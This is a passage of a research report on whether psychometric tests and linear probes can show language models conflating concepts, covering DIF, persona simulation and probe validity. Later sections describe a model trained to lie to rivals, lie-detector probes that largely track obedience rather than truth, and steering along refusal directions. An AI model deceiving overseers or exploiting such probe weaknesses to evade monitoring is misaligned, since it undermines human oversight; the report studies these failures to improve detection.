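The shifts of individual items can separate a change in the trait from a change in an item's intercept. When only the trait changes, each item should shift in proportion to its loading. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the swap raises the trait by half a unit. The expected shifts are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. If the third item shifts by 0.60 instead, the extra 0.40 is a change in its intercept. This calculation uses the other two items as anchors, so it is correct only if their intercepts stayed the same.

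*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, presented at an education research conference in April 2026, looked for such changes in the CES-D, a widely used depression questionnaire. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered it as personas with different demographic characteristics. The study then tested their answers for differential item functioning (DIF) using an item response model for questions with several ordered answers.

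The models' answers did show DIF by gender, but the pattern differed from the one in human data. Taken at face value, this means the models did distinguish men from women, but on the wrong items. A researcher who used them to screen a new questionnaire for unfair items could therefore remove fair items and keep unfair ones.

The evidence for even this much is thin. The study's abstract gives no effect sizes and suggests that the DIF may come more from sampling variation than from the wording of the items. Testing all 20 questionnaire items at the 5% level would produce one false flag per model on average. A placebo test like the one in the chemistry study would help. If comparing two random halves of the simulated women produces as many flags as comparing women with men, the models may not be responding to gender at all.

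### Too little variety within a group

A model can clearly separate two groups and still portray the people within each group as much the same. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared 3,200 Americans with four language models that answered as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Most questions asked for free-text answers on topics such as immigration or what it is like to belong to the group. Each model gave 100 responses per question for each group.

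On nearly every measure, the models' responses varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted each response into one of five categories, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, while participants described a wider range of experiences, including using both "he" and "they". A higher temperature setting makes output more random, but even at 1.4, where GPT-4 began to write nonsense, its responses varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

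The same models could exaggerate differences between groups. GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey girl!" when speaking as a Black woman and with "Hey buddy" when speaking as a White man. The models also sometimes wrote more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. When writing as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 attributed its view of immigration partly to being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

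Tests between groups are harder to interpret when a model's answers vary too little within each group. Suppose men and women differ by 0.2 points on some scale, and the standard deviation within each group is 1 among people but 0.4 in a model's answers. If the model reproduces the 0.2-point gap exactly, its standardised difference is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė avoided this problem by dividing the models' shifts by the human standard deviation.

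Invariance tests can miss the problem because no level up to scalar restricts how widely answers vary. When Cipriani and colleagues compared people with simulated respondents on the AI anxiety questionnaire, scalar invariance held, with a CFI of 0.949. Strict invariance, which requires equal noise in both groups, failed with a CFI of 0.390.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested models from 2023. They argue that newer models will have the same weakness because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text. That is plausible for the initial training on text, but they don't claim this about models trained in other ways, such as from human feedback. Their numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to current models without a new comparison.

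### When groups should be treated differently

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two earlier fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new one.

The benchmark uses two measures. Each of its eight parts has 1,000 questions for which the right answer names one group and 1,000 for which the right answer is to treat both alike. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers to the questions that call for a distinction. Contextual awareness is

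A / (A + D + E)

where A is the number of those correct answers, and D + E is the number of times the model wrongly singled out a group when it should have treated both alike. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness, while random guessing among the three options gives one third on both measures.

Among the ten models tested in 2024, more capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts telling a model to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither men nor women were overrepresented.

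Newer models still score low on the parts of the benchmark that involve value judgements. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, when asked directly, chose the expected group in only 17% of the questions about which stereotyped assumption is more harmful, about half of what guessing would give. A model that merely confused the groups would guess, so a score this low suggests a systematic preference for the "both alike" option.

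The two-step prompt described in the opening section, which has the model decide whether a distinction is justified before it answers, raises difference awareness. But it can do so by making the model distinguish too often. The questions about affirmative action ask whether an occupation should make special efforts to recruit Black or White Americans, and the benchmark expects a distinction only where one group is underrepresented. Working back from the published accuracy figures gives these results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

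| | Correct when groups should differ | Correct when groups should be alike | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77% | 44% | 0.58 |
| Two-step prompt | 90% | 14% | 0.51 |

Overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The two-step prompt replaced some wrongly equal treatment with a larger amount of wrongly unequal treatment.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's own decision in the first step with the correct one or its opposite. This had a large effect on the affirmative action questions, where GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness was 92% with the correct decision and 42% with the opposite one. It often had little effect on the questions about harmful assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% with the correct decision and 65% with the opposite one, but only 46% when asked directly, so its improvement can't have come from recognising which questions called for a distinction.

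The pattern of wrong answers could be more informative than the overall score. On questions that call for a distinction, a model can go wrong by choosing "both alike" or by choosing the wrong group. If it usually picks the right group whenever it picks one, it can tell the groups apart but answers "both alike" too often. If it picks the right and wrong groups about equally often, it may really be treating them as interchangeable.

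## When do these tests give a wrong answer?

Psychometricians developed invariance and DIF tests for people. The calculations assume, for example, that one exam candidate's answers don't depend on another's and that candidates differ a good deal in ability. These assumptions usually hold for people, but language models often break them. Depending on which assumption fails, a test may report a difference that isn't there or miss that two concepts have merged.

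### Runs that are not independent

The chemistry study ran six chatbots 20 times each, which gave 120 rows of answers. If 120 separate people had answered an item and 72 of them had got it right, their accuracy would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 9 percentage points either side. But a chatbot that gets an item right once will probably get it right again, so the second run adds little information. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a design effect:

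D = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of rows per cluster (20 runs per chatbot), and ρ is the correlation between two rows from the same cluster. Dividing the number of rows by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent respondents that would give the same precision.

| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Design effect | Effective respondents out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 |
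| 0.2 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 |

The value of ρ has to be estimated for each item. If it were 0.9, the interval around 60% would extend about 37 points on either side instead of 9. Extra runs would hardly help, since 1,000 runs per chatbot would raise the effective sample only from 6.63 to 6.67.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, measured how much information repeating a question adds. They gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and repeated every question 30 or 50 times at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these held only as much information as 214 to 296 independent answers, or roughly one per scenario. The calculation groups answers by scenario rather than by model, so it can't supply the ρ for the chemistry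 study. Chatbots' answers also vary more at ordinary settings.

Whether to correct for clustering depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to describe only these six chatbots can treat the runs as a sample of their behaviour. For a claim about chatbots in general, the sample size is six, and standard corrections for clustering work poorly with so few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50 and report that with 11 to 20 models, a test at the 5% level gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Ignoring the clusters makes confidence intervals too narrow, so differences look more significant than they are and equivalence tests pass too easily.

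### Models that are related

Different models aren't fully independent either. In the same study, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios that both could answer, so the panel of 20 named models contained at most 19 distinct ones. Most relationships between models are harder to spot. Two models may share a base model, or one may have learned from the other's outputs, and developers don't always disclose this. Contreras sensibly repeated the analysis without each developer's models in turn, but this check misses relationships between models from different developers.

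Differences in size, which the opening section mentioned, also make scores rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The tasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after the analysis removed the effect of the number of parameters. The ordinary formula for a partial correlation gives a similar drop. If size explains 30% of the variance in each of two tasks, a correlation of 0.64 becomes

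(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.49

Some of the apparent overlap between abilities comes from comparing small models with large ones, but most of the correlation remained after adjusting for model size. The amount and quality of training data could explain part of the rest, as could shared ancestry among the models.

### Personas that vary too little

Studying one model through many personas avoids these problems, but the personas' answers are too predictable. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, measured this with a Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which every item has the same discrimination. They started with a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated how well they could do 14 tasks without help, seven on a computer and seven on a mobile device, from "not at all" to "very much". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b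 then answered the same items, one per conversation, as 1,300 personas with the same mix of age, education, region and sex as the survey respondents.

Song and Hong fixed the item difficulties at the human values and calculated each item's infit. This statistic divides the actual scatter of the answers around the Rasch model's predictions by the expected scatter, so 1 is normal and lower values mean the answers are too predictable. Infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 for the human answers. For the personas, it was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 items. The other two concerned scanning for malware, which the language model treated as far harder than people did. When 200 of the personas answered again on three occasions, the variance in a persona's answers to the same item was only 0.38 of what the human-based Rasch model implied for the computer items and 0.34 for the mobile ones. Reliability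 was about 0.94 for the personas, close to the human figures, so it did not reveal these differences.

The personas also included almost nobody who was bad with computers. People chose the lowest option for 21.5% of their answers to the computer items, while personas chose it for 0.2%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% chose it for all seven computer items, but no persona did.

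Thin profiles explain only part of the gap. Song and Hong gave the language model more detail about some personas, including that 25 of them had not used the internet in the past month. Those 25 personas chose the lowest option for 17% of the computer items and mostly chose the next option up. People who reported the same thing chose the lowest option for 78%. The group is small, but the result suggests that the language model avoids the bottom of the scale even when the profile includes the relevant fact.

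Low scatter can produce false signs of DIF. For example, three items might have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 logits for both people and personas, while the personas' answers depend twice as sharply on skill. For skill θ and difficulty b, the personas' log-odds of success are then 2(θ − b), or 2θ − 2b. A Rasch model fitted to the personas alone assumes a slope of 1, so it will estimate the difficulties as −2, 0 and 2. The easiest item will seem one logit easier for personas than for people and the hardest one logit harder, although the only real difference is that personas answer less noisily. In Song and Hong's data, estimating the difficulties from the personas' answers likewise spread the items much further apart, and the low infit disappeared. Letting the discrimination differ between the groups before testing the difficulties guards against this error.

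### Small samples and failed estimates

Small samples mainly cause these tests to miss real differences. Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Lagrange Multiplier Test for Assessing Measurement Invariance*, simulated ten-item tests that almost met the assumptions of the analysis. The most standard version of their test detected a 0.7-logit error in one item's difficulty in 31% of samples of 200 respondents and 94% of samples of 1,000. When the trait had a strongly skewed distribution, which is plausible for a set of personas with hardly any unskilled members, detection fell to 13% and 41%. Extra personas are easy to generate, so there is little reason to settle for 200, but they have to be different personas, not more runs of the same ones.

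Sometimes the estimation fails. Song and Hong could not get a usable result for the computer items from the personas alone, because only 16 of 9,100 answers used the lowest option, which left almost no data for estimating its threshold. Merging the two lowest options fixed this, but doing the same to the human data would have given 26% of people the lowest possible score on the computer scale, making the questionnaire worse for the sake of the simulation.

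Failed estimates can also bias a study of conflation. Some programs report an error instead of a result when an estimated correlation exceeds 1, which often happens when two traits are completely merged. A researcher who studies 40 models, drops the ten that produced errors and averages the rest may have dropped the ten models that most clearly merge the traits. Studies should therefore report the failures, preferably with a simpler statistic such as HTMT for the models that failed.

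### Groups that do not overlap

DIF analysis compares respondents of equal ability, so the two groups' scores must overlap. If students score between 4 and 16 on the rest of a 20-item test and models score between 16 and 19, the groups overlap only at 16. The Mantel-Haenszel method will then use only the respondents who scored 16. Logistic regression will use all the data, but it assumes that the curve fitted to the students continues in the same way above 16, where there are no students to confirm it.

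This is common with capable models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, had eight model configurations imitate 536 middle-school students on 15 fraction problems. Without further guidance, the simulated students were too accurate and too alike. When nearly every respondent gets an item right, its estimated difficulty depends on a handful of mistakes. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its thinking mode, the items' difficulty ranking correlated at only 0.24 with the ranking from the real students, and the difficulty estimates were typically off by 6.3 logits.

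Zhou and colleagues then gave each simulated student a list of skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and stated which ones the student had mastered. This raised the correlation to 0.86 and cut the error to 1.3 logits, even when the mastered skills were chosen at random. The method restores the missing variety, but the prompt now names the skills that the items test. That is fine for estimating difficulty but a drawback for studying conflation, because the researcher has already separated the skills for the model.

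### A flaw that every item shares

Better data would fix most of the problems described so far. But as the section on DIF mentioned, the analysis can't find a flaw that affects every item equally, even with a million independent respondents. A small example shows how the results change as a flaw spreads through a scale.

Suppose a language model rates sales staff and office staff on three aspects of helpfulness. The two groups are equally helpful, but the model sees the sales staff as more diligent and adds half a point to some of their helpfulness ratings. A researcher matches employees on their total and compares the groups item by item. If the items are otherwise alike, the gap that remains on each item is its own bonus minus the average bonus across the three items:

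| Ratings with the bonus | Gap on item 1 | Gap on item 2 | Gap on item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 only | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Items 1 and 2 | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| All three items | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one of the three items is contaminated, the analysis identifies it correctly, although the two sound items appear to have small flaws in the opposite direction. When two are contaminated, the only sound item shows the largest gap. Testing companies often remove the item with the largest gap and repeat the analysis, which here would remove the only rating that measured helpfulness alone. When all three are contaminated, the gaps disappear and the scale passes, even though every sales employee has received 1.5 undeserved points.

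Matching on the rest score instead of the total doesn't help in the last case, because the other items contain the same bonus. Only an outside measure of helpfulness would reveal it. Most items in a professionally edited exam are probably sound, but this is much less safe to assume of a language model's ratings, because one misunderstanding can affect every item on a scale.

### The choice of anchors

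Answers show an item's difficulty only relative to other items (see the section on DIF). *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) concludes that DIF is a property of pairs of items, not of individual items.

An example from Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, illustrates the consequences. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school take a test with three arithmetic items. One is a plain subtraction, 365 − 277. Another requires knowing that multiplication comes before addition, and the third involves adding fractions. With the subtraction set to zero in each group, the difficulties in logits are:

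| Item | Primary pupils | Secondary pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0 | 0 |
| Order of operations | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Fractions | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The fractions item is half a logit harder than the order-of-operations item in both groups. The difficulty of the subtraction item relative to these two differs by 1.5 logits between the groups. A researcher who anchors on the subtraction item will report that the other two favour secondary pupils, while one who anchors on the other two will report that only the subtraction item is faulty and that it disadvantages secondary pupils.

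Both analyses fit the data equally well, and a larger sample would not show which is right, because they are equivalent descriptions of the same differences. But the choice of anchor changes the conclusions about the pupils. In the paper's example, half of the secondary group would pass a given standard with one anchor and about 10% with the other.

Curriculum experts could help here by arguing that any pupil of either age should manage the subtraction. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a language model should find equally easy in English and Swahili, so the multilingual study in the section on DIF had to choose its anchors by a statistical rule. Other anchors could have produced different flags and a different estimate of how much ability the models lose in Swahili.

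Statistical rules for choosing anchors still require an assumption. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) propose aligning the two groups' scales with the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. They look for the alignment at which a few items account for most of the difference between the groups, which is where the index is highest. In the pupils' example, treating the subtraction as flawed gives differences of 1.5, 0 and 0, with a Gini index of 0.67. Treating the other two items as flawed gives 0, 1.5 and 1.5, with an index of 0.33, so the rule would select the subtraction as the flawed item. This is the right choice if flaws are rare, but it may not be when models answer in another language and nearly half of the items shift.

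Bechger and colleagues prefer to report the differences for all pairs of items and look for clusters of items whose distances from each other are the same in both groups. They tried this on 15 items from an intelligence test that one group of 12-year-olds took on paper and another on a computer. The items looked the same on screen, but about 22% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and the items fell into three rough clusters. We should therefore expect a comparison between students with a printed exam and chatbots with a PDF to show some DIF that has nothing to do with concepts.

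### Differences that cancel out

Flaws in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model rates women half a point too high on one item and half a point too low on another, the scale averages for women and men will agree. Item-level tests can detect both flaws, but comparing only scale scores will miss them. Removing either item would create a gap between the averages.

Averages can also hide a merger that affects only part of a scale. Two three-item scales have nine correlations between their items. If one pair correlates at 0.9 and the other eight at 0.2, the average is 0.28. With an average correlation of 0.6 within each scale, HTMT is 0.46, the same as for the employees who kept the two traits apart in the invented example from the section on factor models. The model may still be treating the two items in that one pair as the same question, which would show up only in the full table of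 correlations.

### Good statistics from meaningless items

A questionnaire can pass every test in this report and still measure nothing in particular. Andrew Maul demonstrated this in three studies in 2017, which *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes and partly repeats. Maul took eight statements about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a meaningless word. The answers had a reliability of 0.91 and a clear factor structure, and they correlated at 0.41 with answers to the original questionnaire. He then replaced the whole statements, first with placeholder Latin and then with only item numbers. Reliability rose to 0.96 in both cases, and one factor accounted for 92% and 98% of the shared variance, respectively.

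Arias et al. asked 610 people to answer the gavagai items and then say whether they had given the word a meaning. About 81% had, so most people were answering based on a meaning they had invented. The answers of the other 19% had a very different structure. In a further study, 548 people rated themselves on invented adjectives such as "cethonit". A one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, but a model with three types of respondent described the data better: people who chose the middle option, people who disagreed with everything, and people who answered more or less at random. Arias et al. defend factor analysis by arguing that it correctly showed the answers were correlated, and that the mistake would be to assume that only a common trait can make answers correlate.

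Language models readily assign a meaning to odd text, and many have strong answering habits, so equal loadings and intercepts don't show that a model's answers and people's answers reflect the same concept. If people took "gavagai" to mean intelligence and a model answered as if it meant mood, both could still respond consistently to eight nearly identical statements, and their responses could pass every level of invariance testing.

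A useful control is a version of the questionnaire with invented words in place of the key nouns. If the scales overlap just as much in this version, the overlap probably comes from the format of the questions. The invented words should be new, because a known one like "gavagai", which comes from a famous philosophical example, will be in any large model's training data.

### When the statistical model is wrong

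Most of these analyses assume local independence, which means that respondents with the same trait level give unrelated answers to different items. The assumption fails when two items are near-duplicates, or when a model answers a whole questionnaire in one prompt and its earlier answers influence the later ones.

Guastadisegni and colleagues simulated the consequences. Their data contained no DIF, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm in about 5% of samples. In one set of simulations, an extra influence linked half of the ten items. The most standard version of the test gave these false alarm rates:

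| Strength of the extra influence | Respondents | One item tested | Five items tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 8% | 7% |
| Strong | 200 | 9% | 39% |
| Strong | 1,000 | 41% | 98% |

The extra influence was equally strong in both groups, but the groups differed in their average trait level. A single-factor model probably attributes part of the extra influence to the trait, so it predicts the wrong group difference for the linked items. A version of the test designed to tolerate misspecification did no better overall, with rates of 45% and 94% in the last row.

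Larger samples made the errors more frequent, so generating thousands of personas to gain precision may make the problem worse. Asking each item in its own conversation is safer, as is adding a factor for the items that belong together. A placebo analysis like the Weizmann team's, which draws both groups from the same population, catches some false alarms but would miss this one, because the error depends on a difference in trait level between the groups. A better control would be simulated data with the same dependence between items, the same gap between the groups and no DIF.

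The results also depend on the assumed shape of the relationship between trait and score. Using ordinary factor analysis, the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and was related to model size. That analysis assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line with ability, which can't be right near 100% or near the level of guessing. Rescaling the scores to allow for these limits and adding model size as a predictor reduced the largest factor's share to 41%.

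Rescaling the scores seems to have reduced the dominant factor's share, although the thesis concludes that including size exposed that factor as an illusion. With rescaled scores, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14% before size was included, and 41%, 36% and 14% after. A researcher who used the straight-line version might have concluded that models have one general ability, even though much of the factor's dominance came from the choice of scale.

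### Is invariance necessary at all?

Some researchers, including the political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), think that requiring invariance is excessive. Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers attitudes to personal freedom and equality and is widely used to compare countries, fails invariance tests across countries. Welzel and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem. They argue that the items jointly define the concept, much as income and education might jointly define social status, so they don't have to correlate in the same way everywhere. In their view, a country's score is useful if it relates to other facts about the country as theory predicts.

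The statisticians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke object that once items differ between groups, any comparison depends on how much weight each item gets. Partial invariance bases the comparison on the stable items, but the unstable ones may cover an important part of the concept, and setting them aside changes what is being compared. The personality psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner argue that few questionnaires pass strict tests in many cultures, so insisting on a pass discourages worthwhile research. They would rather ask what the scores predict.

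Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied to Welzel's team that ignoring failures of invariance does distort conclusions. They also questioned the premise that the items define the concept instead of reflecting it, because under that premise it is hard to tell whether an item is faulty.

The sceptics have a good case for broad comparisons, where a few unequal intercepts are tolerable if a country's or a model's scores predict what they should. But checking predictions is a much weaker test for conflation, because a score that partly reflects a second concept can predict well because of that concept. For example, helpfulness ratings that partly reflect diligence will predict promotions if diligent people get promoted, and the correlation would look like evidence that the ratings are valid. Finding out which concept a rating reflects requires examining the items.

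The dispute is a reason not to read too much into a failed test. If a respected index of human values fails across countries, the same failure in a language model is little evidence that the model confuses concepts. A pass also has limits. Sočan shows that even with scalar invariance and equal group averages, the total scores of two individuals from different groups are comparable only if the test is equally reliable in both groups.

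### Assumptions and checks

The table lists the assumptions in the order in which this section discussed them.

| Assumption | How language models break it | Direction of the error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows are independent | Repeated runs and related models give nearly the same answers | Differences look too significant, and equivalence tests pass too easily | Resample whole models, not runs; leave out one developer at a time |
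| Correlations across models reflect the concepts | Larger models do better at everything | Distinct abilities look merged | Adjust for size; study one model at a time |
| Answers vary as much as people's | Personas answer predictably and avoid extreme options | False DIF on the easiest and hardest items | Compare the scatter and the use of each option; let discrimination differ |
| The sample is adequate and estimation succeeds | There are few distinct models, and some options go unused | Real differences go unnoticed, and complete mergers drop out of the results | Calculate power beforehand; report every failure |
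| The groups overlap in ability | Models score near the maximum | Either direction, because the result depends on a few respondents or on an assumed curve | Plot both groups' scores; add harder items |
| Most items are sound | One misunderstanding affects every rating | The flaw disappears, or a sound item gets the blame | Match on a measure from outside the test |
| The anchors work equally in both groups | A change of language or format shifts many items | Either direction, for the items and for the groups' abilities | Repeat with other anchors; examine pairs of items |
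| Flaws do not cancel out | Opposite errors affect different items | Real differences and partial mergers go unnoticed | Report each item and each correlation |
| Consistent answers reflect the intended concept | Models invent a meaning or answer from habit | Poor measurement looks sound | Use a nonsense version and an outside criterion |
| The statistical model is correct | Earlier answers affect later ones, and scores have limits | False alarms, which large samples make worse, or an exaggerated general factor | Use separate conversations; simulate data with the same dependence and no DIF; try another scale |

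## What does probing a model's internals add?

Every test so far has used only a model's answers. If the model's weights are open, a researcher can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Those numbers may differ between diligence and helpfulness even when the answers don't.

### How a linear probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from these activations.

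To build a probe for diligence, a researcher gives the model 500 descriptions of diligent employees and 500 of lazy ones. The researcher records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token before the model answers. The simplest probe subtracts one average from the other:

w = mean activations (diligent) − mean activations (lazy)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new description with activations h, the probe's score is h · w, computed by multiplying the corresponding numbers in h and w and adding up the products. Logistic regression is another common way to find a direction.

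The researcher then scores descriptions not used to fit the probe. This is essential because a linear probe with 4,096 numbers per example can almost always separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diligent employee scores higher than a randomly chosen lazy one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for one that does no better than chance, and 0 for one that ranks every pair in the wrong order.

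### Do two concepts share a direction?

A researcher who has a probe for each concept can measure the angle between the probes' directions. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 means the probes have something in common.

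That something may only be the training examples. Suppose the model represents diligence and helpfulness along perpendicular directions a and b of equal length. The researcher fits both probes to the same descriptions, half of them on each side of each label, and the two labels correlate at ρ. The diligent employees are then more helpful than average, so the fitted directions are proportional to

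- diligence: a + ρb
- helpfulness: b + ρa

and their cosine is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). With a correlation of 0.5 in the descriptions, the cosine is 0.8, although the model keeps the concepts completely apart. Balanced descriptions, with as many diligent and unhelpful employees as diligent and helpful ones, avoid the problem.

A small cosine can mislead too, because one concept may have several directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truthfulness probes transferred poorly between tasks and had nearly perpendicular directions. Stronger models may be more consistent. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes transferred to negated statements on all six topics in Llama 3.1 70B and on none in Llama 2 7B. A useful baseline is therefore the cosine between two diligence probes fitted to different sets of texts. If it is no higher than the cosine between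 the diligence and helpfulness probes, the comparison between diligence and helpfulness is uninformative.

Testing a probe on cases where the concepts diverge is more direct. For example, the test set could contain only employees who are diligent and unhelpful, or lazy and helpful. A good diligence probe will rank the first group higher, with an AUROC near 1. A probe that tracks a general impression of a good worker will have an AUROC near 0.5, because each group has one good quality and one bad one.

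Neither method shows that the direction affects what the model does. To test this, the researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it runs. If adding the diligence direction also raises the model's answers about helpfulness, the two concepts share some of the computation that produces the answers.

### What a probe can get wrong

A probe may learn a task from its training examples instead of finding something the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. To test whether activations encode parts of speech, for example, the researcher also assigns every distinct word a random part of speech and trains a second probe on those labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised the words. Selectivity is the first probe's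 accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, when selectivity is low, it is unclear what the probe has relied on.

Testing a probe on random labels is an imperfect check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real labels, although other tests had suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

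A control should also preserve the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would help a model answer without one. Activations from early positions in the chain helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The controls shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which left position as the only clue. The real probes beat these controls by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.

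Sometimes the prompt contains the label that a probe is trained to predict. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) trained probes for personality traits in 14 models. The probes were perfect in every case when the text ended with a "Yes" or "No" answer to whether a statement described the model, but in only 0.6% of cases when the model simply made the statement. Blas and colleagues attribute the difference to the words "Yes" and "No", which a probe can detect even if it picks up nothing about personality.

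Activations also contain information that has little effect on the output. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) fitted directions for the Big Five to Llama 3.3 70B's portrayals of 406 fictional characters. The directions were nearly perpendicular and reliably separated adjectives, such as those describing extraverts from those describing introverts. Steering along them changed which statements the model picked from a list but had only a limited effect on its open-ended writing. So even when a probe separates two traits well, the model may not keep them apart when it writes.

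### When the training data never separate two concepts

The most serious problem for a study of conflation is a training set in which the two concepts always coincide. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value always matches the expected answer, so a probe trained on these conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

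Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was clearly there, even though the first probe's score looks as if the model had stopped representing the truth. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret value, so they may only have detected a copy of it.

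Lie detectors built from probes have the same weakness. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes from earlier work on data that set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction and the false one, "[11]", followed it. In others, the false answer was the more likely one, or matched the private belief of a character the model was playing. A separate test placed true and false answers after the same prompt, which told the model to be, for instance, a flat-earther. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B include:

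| Training data for the probe | Same role-play prompt | Truth is unlikely | Truth contradicts the character | Truth breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
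| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column suggests that the four older probes largely track obedience. To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that an obedient answer was no longer always a true one. This training targeted the confusions in the last three tests, so the new probe's perfect scores there are unsurprising, and its role-play result is better evidence. Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the last three tests but 0.171 on role-play.

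### Harmfulness and refusal

Models refuse requests mostly because the requests are harmful, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether they distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

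The result depended on the token. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they resembled other accepted requests. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a cake recipe, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. On its own, this is weak evidence about refusal, because the answer was already "No". A request to make a bomb gives stronger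 evidence, because the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have strengthened "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal regardless of the question.

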